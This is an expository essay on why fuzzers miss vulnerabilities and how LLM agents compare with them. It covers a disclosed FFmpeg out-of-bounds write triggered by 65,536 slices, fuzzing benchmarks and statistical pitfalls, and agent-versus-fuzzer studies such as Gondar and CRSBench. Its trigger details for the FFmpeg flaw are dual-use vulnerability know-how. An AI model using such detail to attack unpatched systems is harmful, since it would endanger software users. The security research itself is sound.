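*Detecting a 21-Year-Old FFmpeg Vulnerability Using LLM-Augmented Datalog Analysis* (2026) explains that the counter that numbers the slices has 32 bits and no upper limit. Ordinary video has only a few slices per frame, so the difference in size never matters. But if a frame has 65,536 slices, numbered from zero, the last one is number 65,535. When FFmpeg smooths a block of that slice at the edge of the picture, the block's slice number matches the marker next to it. FFmpeg then treats the position outside the picture as a real neighbour and writes outside its allocated memory.

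Every line involved in the bug runs when FFmpeg plays an ordinary video. Ordinary videos also produce both results of the comparison, a match between blocks of the same slice and a mismatch at the edge of the picture. So a fuzzer can reach full line and even branch coverage without getting any closer to triggering the bug.

AFL's rough counts of how often each jump occurs do not help much either. AFL puts everything from 128 upward in a single band, so it does not distinguish a frame with 60,000 slices from one with 200. The fuzzer also can't write 65,535 into the file as the slice number, because FFmpeg gets that number by counting slices, not by reading it from the file. The fuzzer would have to build a frame with tens of thousands of valid slices, and for most of the way it would get no feedback that it was getting closer.

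Such a file can fit within the 1-megabyte limit that GitHub gives for AFL. In the usual H.264 byte format, each slice starts with at least four bytes of framing, so 65,536 slices take up a quarter of a megabyte before any picture data. An H.264 fuzzer with an adjustable number of slices could probably trigger the bug quickly if its author thought to try very large numbers. So could a fuzzer that treated ranges of the slice counter as coverage. Anthropic's claim that every fuzzer missed the bug applies only to the fuzzers that people ran.

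Anthropic also says that automated tools had exercised the faulty line five million times, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). That number is small for a fuzzer. At 80,000 inputs a minute, a line that runs once per input reaches five million in about an hour. If the line runs once per slice, 76 frames of the size needed to trigger the bug would reach the same count.

If five million failure-free runs were independent, one could be 95% confident that the chance of failure per run was below about 1 in 1.7 million. That bound applies only to inputs like the ones the fuzzer was generating, but someone looking for a vulnerability would choose inputs deliberately.

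The bug's age of 16 years is counted from 2010, when developers reorganised the code and made a mistake from 2003 exploitable. OSS-Fuzz did not exist for the first six of those 16 years.

The 2026 analysis describes NeuroLog, a tool that uses a language model to extract facts from source code and a logic program to reason about them. NeuroLog also detected the flaw, but only after Anthropic had disclosed it, and a bug is much easier to find once it is known to exist. Still, the result supports the idea that this mistake is easier to see by reading the code than by running it. A reader can notice the mismatch between a 16-bit table and a 32-bit counter without producing a frame with 65,536 slices.

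#### Inputs too large and runs too long

Fuzzers depend on speed, so they limit the size of each input and the length of each run. Some bugs occur only beyond those limits. CVE-2022-40303, in the XML library libxml2, requires an input of more than 2 gigabytes. Another, in Poppler, occurs when a 32-bit counter wraps around to zero after more than four billion increments, and the test that demonstrated it took 12 hours.

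GitHub puts the usual time limit at 1 to 10 milliseconds per input. OSS-Fuzz allows about 25 seconds before it reports a timeout, still far short of 12 hours. GitHub says mainstream fuzzers have no effective strategy for either kind of bug and recommends other methods, including reading the code by hand.

#### Bugs in files that fuzzers had tested

*Revelio*, by Hou, Wang, Lyu and colleagues, tests an agent of the same name on nine randomly chosen, heavily fuzzed OSS-Fuzz projects. A cheap model scanned every file and suggested possible vulnerabilities. A stronger model then tried to write an input to trigger each of the most promising ones, and a sanitizer checked whether it worked. For about $300 in total, Revelio found 19 vulnerabilities in files that fuzzers had already tested. Its developers report that they confirmed 14 by hand and that maintainers confirmed another five, for which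 CVEs were requested. Two of the vulnerabilities with CVEs had been there for almost ten years.

Because the projects were chosen at random, this result is more informative than a list of an agent's best finds. It suggests that heavily fuzzed software commonly contains memory errors that a cheap agent can find. It is much weaker evidence about why fuzzers missed them. A file counts as fuzzed if a fuzzer ran some of its code, so a harness may never have called the vulnerable function. Hou and colleagues plausibly attribute the misses to rare branches and subtle interactions between functions, but they do not trace the cause of each miss.

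### Failures that no oracle catches

Sometimes a fuzzer triggers a bug without detecting it. Giving a file to the wrong user, for example, is a serious failure, but it doesn't crash the program. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) points out that such logic bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools look for.

A fuzzer can miss even memory errors if it runs with the wrong sanitizer, and MemorySanitizer needs a separate build of the software. Seven of Revelio's 19 findings were integer overflows, which AddressSanitizer does not report unless they lead to a bad memory access. A fuzzer that runs only with AddressSanitizer could trigger such an overflow every day without reporting it.

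This can't explain the FFmpeg flaw, because a write outside a memory block is just what AddressSanitizer detects.

A bug can also survive because developers leave it unfixed after fuzzing finds it, as with many bugs in Ding and Le Goues's study. If an agent later finds such a bug, the tracker should show that fuzzing had already found it, provided that the old report is public and someone recognises the two bugs as the same.

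### Proofs for existing harnesses

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a software verification company, published a way to remove chance from the test. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) says the work involved 239 harnesses, all from OSS-Fuzz.

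A fuzzer runs a harness on a sample of inputs and checks that none causes a failure. Claude expressed the same expectation as a mathematical statement that the program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. It then wrote a proof, and a program called Rocq checked every step, so the result does not depend on trusting Claude's reasoning. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. The work took a few weeks.

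A proof of this kind cannot succeed while a failing input exists, so trying to write one is also a way of finding bugs. OpenNET reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. They included a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used XML library, and some logic errors.

This evidence is very useful for judging survival claims. The proofs started from existing harnesses, so a missing harness can't explain why most of these bugs survived. The fuzzers had an entry point and should eventually have found the memory errors, given enough time and no limit on input size. Hundreds of bugs in 123 libraries is an average of at least one or two per library, in code that many people would have called well tested.

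Some of those misses may be due more to limits on input size than to the difficulty of the search. The size limit for proofs allows a bug that needs a 10-megabyte file, but AFL's limit does not, and the published totals don't count such bugs separately. Neither approach would have found the libxml2 bug that needs more than 2 gigabytes.

The proofs cover only single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor, and running on a model of Linux with a fixed amount of memory. They leave out faults that involve libraries loaded while the program runs or misbehaving hardware. Anthropic also published specifications for harnesses that it could not prove, so the 239 it did prove may be easier than average. A proof also doesn't cover functions that its harness never calls, and if the harness calls the library wrongly, the proof shows only that those wrong calls are safe.

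### What a survival claim proves

A fairly easy experiment would settle most claims about why a bug survived fuzzing. A tester converts the agent's triggering input to the format that the project's existing harness expects, then runs it through that harness with the same sanitizers that OSS-Fuzz uses. If the harness crashes, the fuzzers could have found the bug but didn't. If it doesn't crash, the coverage from that run shows whether the faulty code executed.

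| Why the bug survived | What the replayed input does | What the agent did better than |
|---|---|---|
| No harness reached the code | Faulty code does not run | The people who chose what to fuzz |
| The harness was faulty | Usually no crash until someone repairs the harness | The person who wrote that harness |
| The failing state never occurred | The harness crashes | The fuzzers, as people had set them up |
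| No oracle caught the failure | Faulty code runs, but no report appears | The available automatic checks |

Only a crash in the existing harness shows that the agent succeeded where the fuzzer's search had failed. Even then, the result is stronger evidence if the harness had run trillions of times rather than a few million, and a better-configured fuzzer might still have found the bug. The FFmpeg flaw is very likely a case where the fuzzer's search failed.

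If fuzzing never ran the faulty code, a fairer test would compare the agent with a fuzzer given a new harness for that code and the same budget. Google's 26 vulnerabilities suggest that the fuzzer would sometimes outperform the agent. The 29 vulnerabilities found in GStreamer were probably due more to the project having only two harnesses than to the skill of the person who found them, though that person's work was good.

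If fuzzing triggers a bug but the sanitizers report nothing, more fuzzing of the same kind would not have found it. An agent that recognises the failure has a real advantage over the sanitizers, but that advantage could shrink if someone wrote an automatic check for the rule the bug breaks.

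## How fuzzers are tested against one another, and what is disputed

Replaying an agent's input through an existing harness can show why fuzzing missed a particular bug, but not which method finds more bugs overall. To learn that, researchers have to run both methods on the same programs with the same budget and count what each one finds. They have compared fuzzers this way for about a decade, and they still disagree about which programs to use, what to count and how often to repeat each run.

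### The benchmarks

A fuzzing benchmark is a fixed set of programs on which researchers run different fuzzers under the same conditions. In a ground-truth benchmark, researchers know the bugs in advance. Other benchmarks mainly measure how much code each fuzzer covers.

The easiest way to know where a test program's bugs are is to plant them. LAVA-M, from 2016, consists of four small Unix utilities in which a tool automatically planted crashing bugs. Each bug leaves a telltale sign, such as an error message, so researchers can count exactly how many a fuzzer finds. Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, report a few dozen bugs in each of three utilities and more than 2,000 in the fourth, `who`. A fuzzer's total on LAVA-M therefore depends mostly on how it does on `who`. The planted bugs also follow a simple pattern, and LAVA's developers later showed that fairly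 simple techniques could find all of them.

The Cyber Grand Challenge benchmark consists of 296 programs written by hand for a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The programs imitate real services and contain exploitable bugs of many kinds. But they average only 1,774 lines, and many use simple text protocols, so a good score may not carry over to a program the size of OpenSSL. Researchers also tend to test on only some of them. Klees and colleagues found three fuzzers whose developers had tested them on 126, 63 and 17 of the programs, respectively.

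Magma tests fuzzers on real bugs in real programs. Its developers take a previously reported and fixed bug and undo the fix in a recent version of the program. The first release, in 2020, had 118 bugs in seven programs, and the 2025 release has 127 in nine. *The Impact of Magma* (Hazimeh, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) describes the small check that Magma's developers insert at each bug, which records two events. A fuzzer has *reached* the bug when it runs the code that the fix had changed, and has *triggered* it when the input also meets the condition that causes the fault. Magma separately counts whether the fuzzer then *detects* the fault, for example through a sanitizer. These three steps decide whether a bug survives fuzzing, so Magma can show at which step a fuzzer fails.

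Fuzzers can reach many more bugs, by running the code around them, than they trigger. In the seven-day campaigns of *Magma* (2020), all seven fuzzers reached one bug in about 15 seconds. Six of them did not trigger it in the full 168 hours, and with the seventh it went untriggered for an average of 94 hours. In a 24-hour test of the new release, AFL++, Honggfuzz and libFuzzer together reached 77 of the 127 bugs and triggered 43.

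Magma is limited to bugs that someone had already found, and if fuzzers found many of them, it favours fuzzers of the same type. Its bugs also become outdated. When Hazimeh and colleagues updated the benchmark, 57 of the 138 old bugs no longer fitted the current code. They repaired most of those and dropped 11. A transplanted bug may also become impossible to reach in the new version, and every fuzzer then loses points for missing it.

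*FIXREVERTER* (Zhang, Patterson and colleagues, 2022) automated the idea with a tool that searches a program for code that looks like a typical bug fix and reverses it, so nobody has to port old bugs by hand. The fuzzers in the paper's test found 219 distinct bugs, and 19% of those bugs were each found by a single fuzzer. The tool recognises only three kinds of fix, each confined to a single place in the code, so it could not have produced a two-part mistake like the one in FFmpeg.

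*UNIFUZZ* (2020) introduced UniFuzz, which packages 35 fuzzers with 20 real programs and scores the fuzzers on six categories of measure. No fuzzer came out best everywhere, and results on programs with planted bugs did not always match results on real ones. Because the programs are real, testers have to work out which crashes come from the same bug, and the developers found that the choice of crash-analysis tool could change the results significantly. The packaged fuzzers also become outdated, which caused problems for a later study described below.

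Google's FuzzBench is the closest thing to a standard test for comparing fuzzers. Researchers submit a fuzzer, and Google runs it many times and measures how much code it covers. *Fuzzing* (2022), a paper on how the choice of programs and seeds changes the ranking, reports that FuzzBench can draw on more than 650 open-source programs through OSS-Fuzz. FuzzBench can also count bugs, but its main measure is coverage, and the objection to that is that people run fuzzers to find bugs.

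### Coverage or bugs

Most fuzzing runs on well-tested software find no bugs, so the obvious way to rank fuzzers, by the bugs they find, often gives no result. Coverage gives every run a score, and there is some logic to using it, since a fuzzer can't find a bug in code it never runs.

*On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking* (Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman, 2022) tested whether the fuzzer that covers the most code also finds the most bugs. The study ran each of ten fuzzers on each of 24 programs 20 times, for 23 hours per run, using about 13 years of processor time. The researchers chose program versions with many known bugs, but no fuzzer found any bugs in seven of the 24. Metzman was also the lead author of the paper that introduced FuzzBench.

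They compared the measures using Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 when two rankings have the same order, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. For *n* fuzzers,

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *d* is the difference between a fuzzer's two ranks. If four fuzzers finish first, second, third and fourth by coverage, but second, first, fourth and third by bugs, every *d* is 1 and ρ is 1 − 24/60, or 0.6.

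Böhme and colleagues found that coverage and bug counts rose together within a program, with an average correlation above 0.9. But when they ranked the ten fuzzers by coverage and by bugs found, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.50. After one hour of fuzzing, it was 0.38.

The two results are compatible, probably because of how the first was calculated. It correlates a fuzzer's average coverage with its average bug count over a campaign, and neither number can go down. Any fuzzer that keeps making progress will show a high correlation, whether or not it is better than other fuzzers.

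Böhme and colleagues also compared pairs of fuzzers whose differences in both coverage and bug finding were statistically significant. The fuzzer that did better on coverage still did worse on bug finding for 10 to 20% of programs. This disagreement fell to about 4% when they required very strong significance (*p* ≤ 0.0001) on both measures, but only 11 of the 45 pairs met that standard. Requiring strong significance on coverage alone did not reduce the disagreement. They concluded that a fuzzer's developers should report both measures.

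Then in July 2026, *In Bugs We Trust*, by Madadi, Lee and colleagues, again including Böhme, examined whether the bug rankings were themselves reliable. Using a method that psychologists apply to questionnaires, they split the benchmark programs at random into two halves, ranked the fuzzers on each half, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. They averaged the agreement over up to 10,000 random splits. If a benchmark measures something general about a fuzzer, the two rankings should agree.

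| What ranks the fuzzers on each half | FuzzBench programs | Magma programs |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage on both halves | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Bugs on both halves | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Coverage on one half, bugs on the other | 0.63 | 0.61 |

A fuzzer's bug count on one half of the FuzzBench programs was a poor predictor of its bug count on the other half, and its coverage was a better one. The weak agreement found in 2022 may therefore be due less to flaws in coverage as a measure than to noise in bug counts. Bugs are rare, and a fuzzer that happens to suit one program with many bugs can rise several places in the ranking.

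Madadi and colleagues measured an agreement of 0.07 between rankings of fuzzers by bugs found on FuzzBench when each half contained only one program. Knowing which fuzzer found the most bugs in one program was almost no help in predicting which would find the most in another.

This evidence does not show that coverage is the right goal. On Magma, where each program has more known bugs, measuring coverage predicted bug-finding no better than measuring bugs did. A stable measure can also miss what matters. Nearly all these fuzzers use coverage to guide their search, and this similarity may make coverage look like a better predictor than it would be for a tool that works differently. Klees and colleagues give the example of AFLGo, which concentrates on particular, possibly faulty places in a program instead of trying to cover all of it. An AI agent differs from coverage-guided fuzzers much more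 than AFLGo does.

### Runs, seeds and time limits

The most influential criticism of fuzzing experiments comes from Klees and colleagues, who examined 32 papers from 2012 to 2018 that proposed better fuzzers and found problems in every one. Seventeen omitted the number of runs per experiment, which probably means there was only one. Of the 15 with repeated runs, only three showed how much the results varied, and none included a statistical test. Eleven used short time limits. Most used starting inputs without describing them properly.

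To find out whether this mattered, Klees and colleagues spent more than 50,000 processor hours comparing AFL with AFLFast, an improved version by Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury. They ran each fuzzer about 30 times for 24 hours on five programs.

Comparing single runs of two fuzzers could reverse the result. On `nm`, a tool for inspecting compiled code, one run of AFL found just over 1,200 crashing inputs and one run of AFLFast found around 800. Over 30 runs, AFLFast did clearly better, with a median of about 1,250 to AFL's 400. On two other programs, `gif2png` and FFmpeg, the medians differed by about 12 crashes, and 30 runs were not enough to show that the difference was real.

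The starting inputs mattered at least as much. The table shows median crashes after 24 hours, first for runs that started from an empty file and then for runs that started from one small valid file.

| Program | Seed | AFL | AFLFast |
|---|---|---|---|
| `nm` | empty | 448 | 1,239 |
| `nm` | valid | 23 | 24 |
| `objdump` | empty | 6.5 | 29 |
| `objdump` | valid | 5 | 6 |
| `cxxfilt` | empty | 540.5 | 1,400 |
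| `cxxfilt` | valid | 572.5 | 1,364 |
| FFmpeg | empty | 382.5 | 369.5 |
| FFmpeg | valid | 102 | 129 |

AFLFast's large lead over AFL on `nm` disappeared when the fuzzers started from a valid seed. The choice of seed mattered even more for a version of AFL with its coverage feedback switched off. On FFmpeg, that version found no crashes from an empty file but about 5,000 from a generated video, far more than AFL or AFLFast. A researcher could have made any of the three look best by choosing the seed.

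Time limits had a similar effect. With three sample files as seeds, AFLFast led AFL on `nm` by four crashes to none after six hours, but AFL led by 14 to 8 after 24 hours. Both differences were statistically significant, so more six-hour trials would only have made the misleading result more convincing. Klees and colleagues recommended runs of at least 24 hours, with results plotted over time. Böhme and colleagues later found that rankings after 12 hours agreed very strongly with those after 23, but one-hour rankings did not.

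### Crashes that are not separate bugs

All the figures in the last table count crashes that AFL labels unique, but an experiment by Klees and colleagues shows that this label is a poor guide to the number of distinct bugs. They took 57,142 "unique" crashing inputs for `cxxfilt`, which had received years of fixes since the version they fuzzed, and ran each input on all 812 later versions. When a fix stopped an input from crashing the program, they took that fix to define the bug.

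Nearly all of the 57,142 inputs traced back to nine fixes. AFLFast produced many more crashes than AFL (*p* ≈ 10⁻¹⁰), but the difference in actual bugs was small and not quite significant (*p* = 0.066).

Grouping crashes by the functions active at the moment of failure, as ClusterFuzz does, worked much better but still greatly overcounted, giving 595 groups for the nine bugs, an average of 66 each. About 16% of the groups also contained crashes from more than one bug, so a researcher who kept one crash per group could have thrown away the only evidence of a bug. No single run found all nine, and some of the bugs were triggered by only a handful of inputs.

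Overcounting is not always severe. In the 2022 experiment, Böhme and colleagues began with 341,595 reports, and a method close to ClusterFuzz's reduced them to 409. Two professional engineers then reviewed those by hand and found 235 bugs. The automatic count was therefore 74% too high, which is tolerable for some purposes but could easily change which of two fuzzers ranks higher. Grouping reports by the fix that resolves them is more reliable, but it only works after the developers have fixed the bugs.

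### Effect size and significance

Klees and colleagues told researchers to use a statistical test and to say how large the difference was. A small example shows why they need both. Suppose fuzzers A and B each run five times on the same program:

| Fuzzer | Bugs found in each run | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 9, 15, 10, 14 | 12 |
| B | 8, 11, 9, 10, 7 | 9 |

The Vargha-Delaney effect size, written Â₁₂, is the chance that a randomly chosen run of A beats a randomly chosen run of B, with a tie counting as half a win. Five runs of each make 25 pairs. A's runs of 12, 14 and 15 each beat all five of B's, for 15 wins. Its run of 10 beats 7, 8 and 9 and ties with 10, for 3.5. Its run of 9 beats 7 and 8 and ties with 9, for 2.5. The total is 21 out of 25, or 0.84. A value of 0.5 means no difference, and by the usual rule of thumb anything above 0.71 is a large effect.

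The Mann-Whitney test uses the same 21 wins, called *U*, to calculate how often chance alone would produce a result at least this lopsided. If the two fuzzers were equally good, each of the 252 ways to divide the ten results into two groups of five would be equally likely. A does at least as well as it did here in 12 of them, and B does that well in another 12, so the two-sided *p*-value is 24/252, or 0.095. At the usual 5% level, the test does not reject the hypothesis that A and B are equally good.

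A still looks much better than B, and the best guess is that it is. Five runs each are just too few to rule out luck. If ten runs each had shown the same pattern, with every value appearing twice, the *p*-value would have been about 0.01. Failing the test is therefore not evidence that two fuzzers are equally good, and papers that say "no significant difference" after a few runs have usually learned very little. (A one-sided test, which asks only whether A is better, gives 0.048 on the same data. Researchers should choose the test before they see the results.)

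Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024) point out in *SoK* that a two-sided Mann-Whitney test can never reach the 5% significance level when each fuzzer is run only three times. In their example, one fuzzer covers 1,000, 1,001 and 1,002 units of code and another covers 1,205, 1,207 and 1,208. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the test uses only the order of the results, and there are only 20 ways to divide six results into two groups of three. The smallest possible *p*-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.10.

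Schloegel and colleagues recommend at least ten runs, and permutation or bootstrap tests instead of Mann-Whitney. A permutation test shuffles the results between the two groups to see how often the gap between their averages is at least as large as the one observed. Changing the test helps little when there are very few runs, and more runs are the better remedy. Three runs in each group allow only 20 groupings, and on the five-run example the permutation test gives a p-value of 0.087, close to Mann-Whitney's.

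Comparing many fuzzers in pairs raises the chance of a false "significant" result. Ten fuzzers make 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally good and the 45 tests were independent, the chance of at least one such result at the 5% level would be about 90%. Schloegel and colleagues advise first testing whether there is any difference among the whole group, and only then testing which pairs differ.

### What researchers did with the advice

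To see whether the 2018 recommendations had changed anything, Schloegel and colleagues reviewed 150 fuzzing papers, a random half of those published at the main security and software-engineering conferences between 2018 and 2023. Some habits had improved, and 56% of the papers ran at least one experiment for 24 hours. But 55% had an experiment with fewer than ten runs, 63% used no statistical test, and 88% reported no effect size. Another 15% used the Mann-Whitney test with five runs or fewer. A majority used no standard benchmark, and LAVA-M was still the most popular.

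Eight papers also divided computing resources unfairly, and four of those gave the new fuzzer extra preparation time without counting it. Thirty papers left out at least one relevant modern competitor, and four did not compare the new fuzzer with the one it extended.

Many researchers try to avoid these arguments by reporting new bugs in real software, usually counted in CVEs. Schloegel and colleagues checked 339 CVEs claimed by 35 papers. Only 43% were valid and had been fixed or acknowledged by the developers. Developers had ignored 20%, some of them in projects abandoned years before. Another 11% were invalid, and the other 26% were still reserved entries with no public details. Six separate CVEs described the same bug in mjs, a small JavaScript engine whose maintainers never acknowledged the bug.

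The team then tried to reproduce eight of the papers and could not fully confirm the claims of any of them. They had picked papers whose experiments stood out to them while reading, so the result does not mean that all fuzzing research is this fragile. How the claims failed is more useful to know than the number.

- MemLock, a fuzzer that looks for programs running out of memory, found its reported crashes in one program only when the researchers lowered the program's memory limit, which the paper hadn't mentioned. On three programs it had far more "unique" crashes than AFL, but it found three bugs and AFL found four.
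- DARWIN, which won a distinguished paper award, changes its mix of mutations as it learns what works. Its developers reported the best coverage on 15 of 19 programs, and the reproduction found this on 4 of 18. A version that chose the mix at random did about as well, so the learning may have added nothing.
- FuzzJIT's developers reported 16 to 33% more coverage than Fuzzilli in three JavaScript engines. The reproduction found 2 to 12% less. Schloegel and colleagues suspect that the original comparison used the old copy of Fuzzilli that came with UniFuzz.
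- FishFuzz also counted coverage inside the code that AddressSanitizer adds, which the other fuzzers ignored. On one program its lead over AFL++ was 8.4% when measured that way and 1.7% when measured normally.

PolyFuzz is harder to judge. In the files its developers published, PolyFuzz's starting inputs, or seeds, covered 814 jumps in one program, while a competitor's covered 218. The developers said that all the fuzzers used the same seeds in the published experiments, but they did not keep the seed sets, so nobody can check.

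### Machine-learning fuzzers

This dispute also arose over AI-based fuzzing before there were AI agents. Changing one byte of input can send a program down a different branch, and these abrupt changes in behaviour make it hard to calculate which bytes to change. *NEUZZ* (2018) introduced neural program smoothing to get around this problem. A neural network learns to predict which jumps between blocks of code an input will take. Because the network is a smooth function, the fuzzer can compute how much each input byte affects a prediction and mutate the most influential bytes. NEUZZ and its successors reported large gains over ordinary fuzzers in coverage and bugs found.

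In *Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing*, Nicolae, Eisele and Zeller (2023) tested those claims on 23 programs, using more than 11 CPU-years and 5.5 GPU-years. They concluded that the original gains did not hold and that standard fuzzers almost always did better.

They gave two kinds of explanation, the first of which concerns the method. The network is trained on inputs the fuzzer already has, so it can only predict jumps that at least one of those inputs has taken. It can't guide the fuzzer to code that no input has reached, which is the guidance a fuzzer most needs. The network was also bad at predicting rare jumps.

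The second is that the earlier experiments seem to have run every program in a slow mode, restarting it for each input and passing the input through a file. The recommended alternative keeps the program running and can be 2 to 20 times faster. Slow execution greatly reduces an ordinary fuzzer's performance but has little effect on a neural fuzzer, which spends much of its time on its neural network. Some of the papers also left out AFL++ and libFuzzer, which were already the strongest competitors. Nicolae and colleagues built a better version of NEUZZ on top of AFL++. It improved on the original but still usually lost to standard fuzzers, despite having more computing power.

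NEUZZ's developers published a reply blaming the poor results on errors in the re-examination's code and setup, so the question is not settled. The original gains are still not established, and the argument about speed applies whoever is right about the rest.

### Rules that carry over to agents

That argument applies almost unchanged to agents. An agent may run a program only a few hundred times, so a slow harness hardly affects it, but the same harness could prevent a fuzzer from making most of its attempts. A fair comparison needs a current fuzzer in its fastest mode, with a harness that reaches the code in question. Otherwise, the agent may do better only because the fuzzer was set up badly.

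Fuzzers and agents should start with the same information, and each one's preparation should count toward its budget. That information is mostly the seed corpus for a fuzzer, but for an agent it may also include old bug reports and recent code changes, as it did when Big Sleep found the SQLite bug. The agent's budget should include the time spent ranking files and writing harnesses, and any human help. The DARWIN result suggests also running Anthropic's agents on files in random order to see whether the model's rating of the files helps.

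Tests of agents also need repeated runs, because a language model chooses its words partly at random and can investigate differently each time. Each repeat should be a whole campaign, so a thousand agents launched together on one program produce one result. Ten repeats need not be expensive, since Revelio's search of nine projects cost about $300. The study should also show how the number of bugs grew with spending, because a tool that leads early can fall behind later, and later bugs tend to cost exponentially more than early ones.

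Researchers should count bugs by their fixes where possible, much as Groß did with actionable bugs. Counting reports is risky because two agents can describe the same mistake in very different words, and counting CVEs is no better.

Coverage is the steadier of the two measures for fuzzers, but it doesn't suit agents. An agent can read a function, decide that it is safe and never run it, and coverage would not count that work. That leaves agent studies with bug counts, which were so noisy on FuzzBench that a ranking on one program was almost no help in predicting the ranking on another. A result on V8 alone, such as Groß's, therefore can't show that agents beat fuzzers in general. A convincing study will probably need many more programs than the handful that fuzzing papers typically use.

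Known bugs are easier to count, but a language model may have read the original bug report, the fix and even the triggering input during training, a problem that fuzzers don't have. Magma's bugs are all public, and so are the vulnerabilities in CyberGym, a benchmark built for agents. Klees and colleagues worried that developers would tune their fuzzers to any popular benchmark, and proposed regularly replacing part of it with programs that nobody had seen. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, the successor to the Cyber Grand Challenge, partly avoided these problems by planting new bugs in real programs, though people have long doubted whether planted bugs resemble real ones.

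## Agents and fuzzers on the same known bugs

Researchers have reused the bugs planted for DARPA's contest, along with real bugs from public records, to test AI systems. Few of these tests include a fuzzer running alone. Most compare one AI system with another, and some of those systems contain a fuzzer.

### Gondar and Jazzer on Java

Team Atlanta, the group that won AIxCC, made a clean comparison with a fuzzer. In *Contextualizing Sink Knowledge for Java Vulnerability Discovery*, Fleischer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran their hybrid system Gondar and the fuzzer Jazzer on 54 known vulnerabilities in 22 Java projects. Of these, 19 came from public CVEs, 20 came from AIxCC, and the team planted 15.

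Java prevents most of the memory errors that C fuzzers look for, so the test concerns sinks, which are calls that are dangerous if an attacker controls their input, such as one that opens a file or runs an operating-system command. A tool *reaches* a vulnerability when its input makes the program execute the sink. It *exploits* the vulnerability when the input also makes the call do something forbidden, which Jazzer's sanitizers check for. The sanitizer for commands fires if the program tries to run a command whose name begins with "jazze", which would never happen by accident. "Exploited" therefore means only that a sanitizer fired, not that the tool produced a working attack.

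Gondar and the standard version of Jazzer each had three processor cores for 12 hours on each of 53 harnesses. Gondar also used a language model. Jazzer got the default seeds and dictionaries from OSS-Fuzz.

| Configuration | Reached | Exploited |
|---|---|---|
| Jazzer, 3 cores for 12 hours | 26 | 8 |
| Jazzer, 50 cores for 24 hours | 29 | 8 |
| Jazzer, steered towards the known sinks | 27 | 12 |
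| Gondar with its weakest model | 36 | 26 |
| Gondar with its best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46 | 41 |

The larger Jazzer run used 33 times as much processor time as the standard one, about seven processor-years. It reached three more vulnerabilities but did not exploit any more than the standard run. Half the targets had reached 95% of their final coverage within 15 minutes. The larger run reached 21 vulnerabilities that it did not exploit. Fleischer and colleagues attribute 18 of these failures to complicated conditions that random mutation is unlikely to meet, such as an input that must be a valid archive with a particular path inside it.

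This is good evidence that more processors would not have made Jazzer competitive as the team had set it up, but weaker evidence about fuzzing in general. The larger run started from empty seeds for any harness without an OSS-Fuzz corpus. Of the 14 reached-but-unexploited vulnerabilities that Gondar later solved, ten needed input in a strict format, and for seven of those the input was an archive. Fleischer and colleagues report that Jazzer's mutations often broke the format, so the new input no longer reached the sink. A fuzzer with a few valid archives as seeds, and a mutator that kept them valid, would have been a stronger baseline.

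Gondar has one agent that writes inputs to reach a sink and another that starts from such an input and tries to trigger the sanitizer. The team switched off each agent in turn, using GPT-5 as the model. The full system reached 42 vulnerabilities and exploited 37. Without the first agent it reached 29, and without the second it exploited 18. That is still more than double Jazzer's eight, so inputs that only reach the sink help a fuzzer a great deal.

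The fuzzer helped the agents too. Seven of the vulnerabilities were found only when agents and fuzzer worked together. In Team Atlanta's example, Apache ZooKeeper, the agent wrote nearly correct archives and Jazzer's mutations made the remaining changes. When the second agent gave up on a sink, Gondar spent five minutes mutating its failed attempts, which turned 17 to 43% of the failures into successes, depending on the model.

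Fleischer and colleagues report a single count for each configuration, which would fall short of the rules for comparing fuzzers. Luck is still an unlikely explanation for the wide gap between Gondar and fuzzing, since even the worst of the seven models they tried with Gondar exploited 26 vulnerabilities. One run each is not enough to tell whether the difference between 37 and 41 for two strong models is real. The choice of bugs is a bigger concern, because Team Atlanta assembled the test itself and included only sink vulnerabilities, which it built Gondar to find.

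### A fuzzer and a coding agent on 304 bugs

*OSS-CRS* (2026) describes a framework for running AIxCC-style systems on OSS-Fuzz projects. The group behind it also maintains CRSBench, a benchmark that provides a broader test of the same question across several languages. OSS-CRS's *CRSBench Results* compares each project's own fuzzer with Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, on 304 vulnerabilities. Claude Code ran the Claude Opus 4.6 model with only basic instructions to look for bugs. Each method had three trials per task, with a limit of eight hours.

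| | Fuzzer found it | Fuzzer missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent found it | 74 | 170 |
| Agent missed it | 6 | 54 |

The agent found 244 of the bugs (80%), and the fuzzer found 80 (26%). The agent missed six of the 80 bugs the fuzzer found.

These totals count a bug as found if any of the three trials found it. In a single trial, the success rate was 63% for the agent and 25% for the fuzzer, so the agent still leads by a factor of two and a half. The two extra trials added 17 percentage points for the agent and almost nothing for the fuzzer. Counting the best of three favours the method whose results vary more between trials, so the single-trial rates are the better guide to what one run achieves.

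Successful runs averaged 28 minutes for the fuzzer and 33 for the agent. The published results don't show whether the fuzzer had stopped finding new bugs by the eighth hour, which matters because Klees and colleagues saw one fuzzer overtake another between six and 24 hours. They also leave out the fuzzers' starting inputs, which made more difference than the choice of fuzzer in some of Klees and colleagues' experiments. Across 304 bugs, though, a threefold gap is hard to attribute to starting inputs alone.

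### The AIxCC finals, during and after the contest

In the 2025 finals, each team's system ran unattended on open-source C and Java software in which DARPA had planted vulnerabilities. No team had seen the challenges beforehand. An early version of Gondar found seven of the planted vulnerabilities. This is better evidence for Gondar than its team's own benchmark because DARPA chose the bugs.

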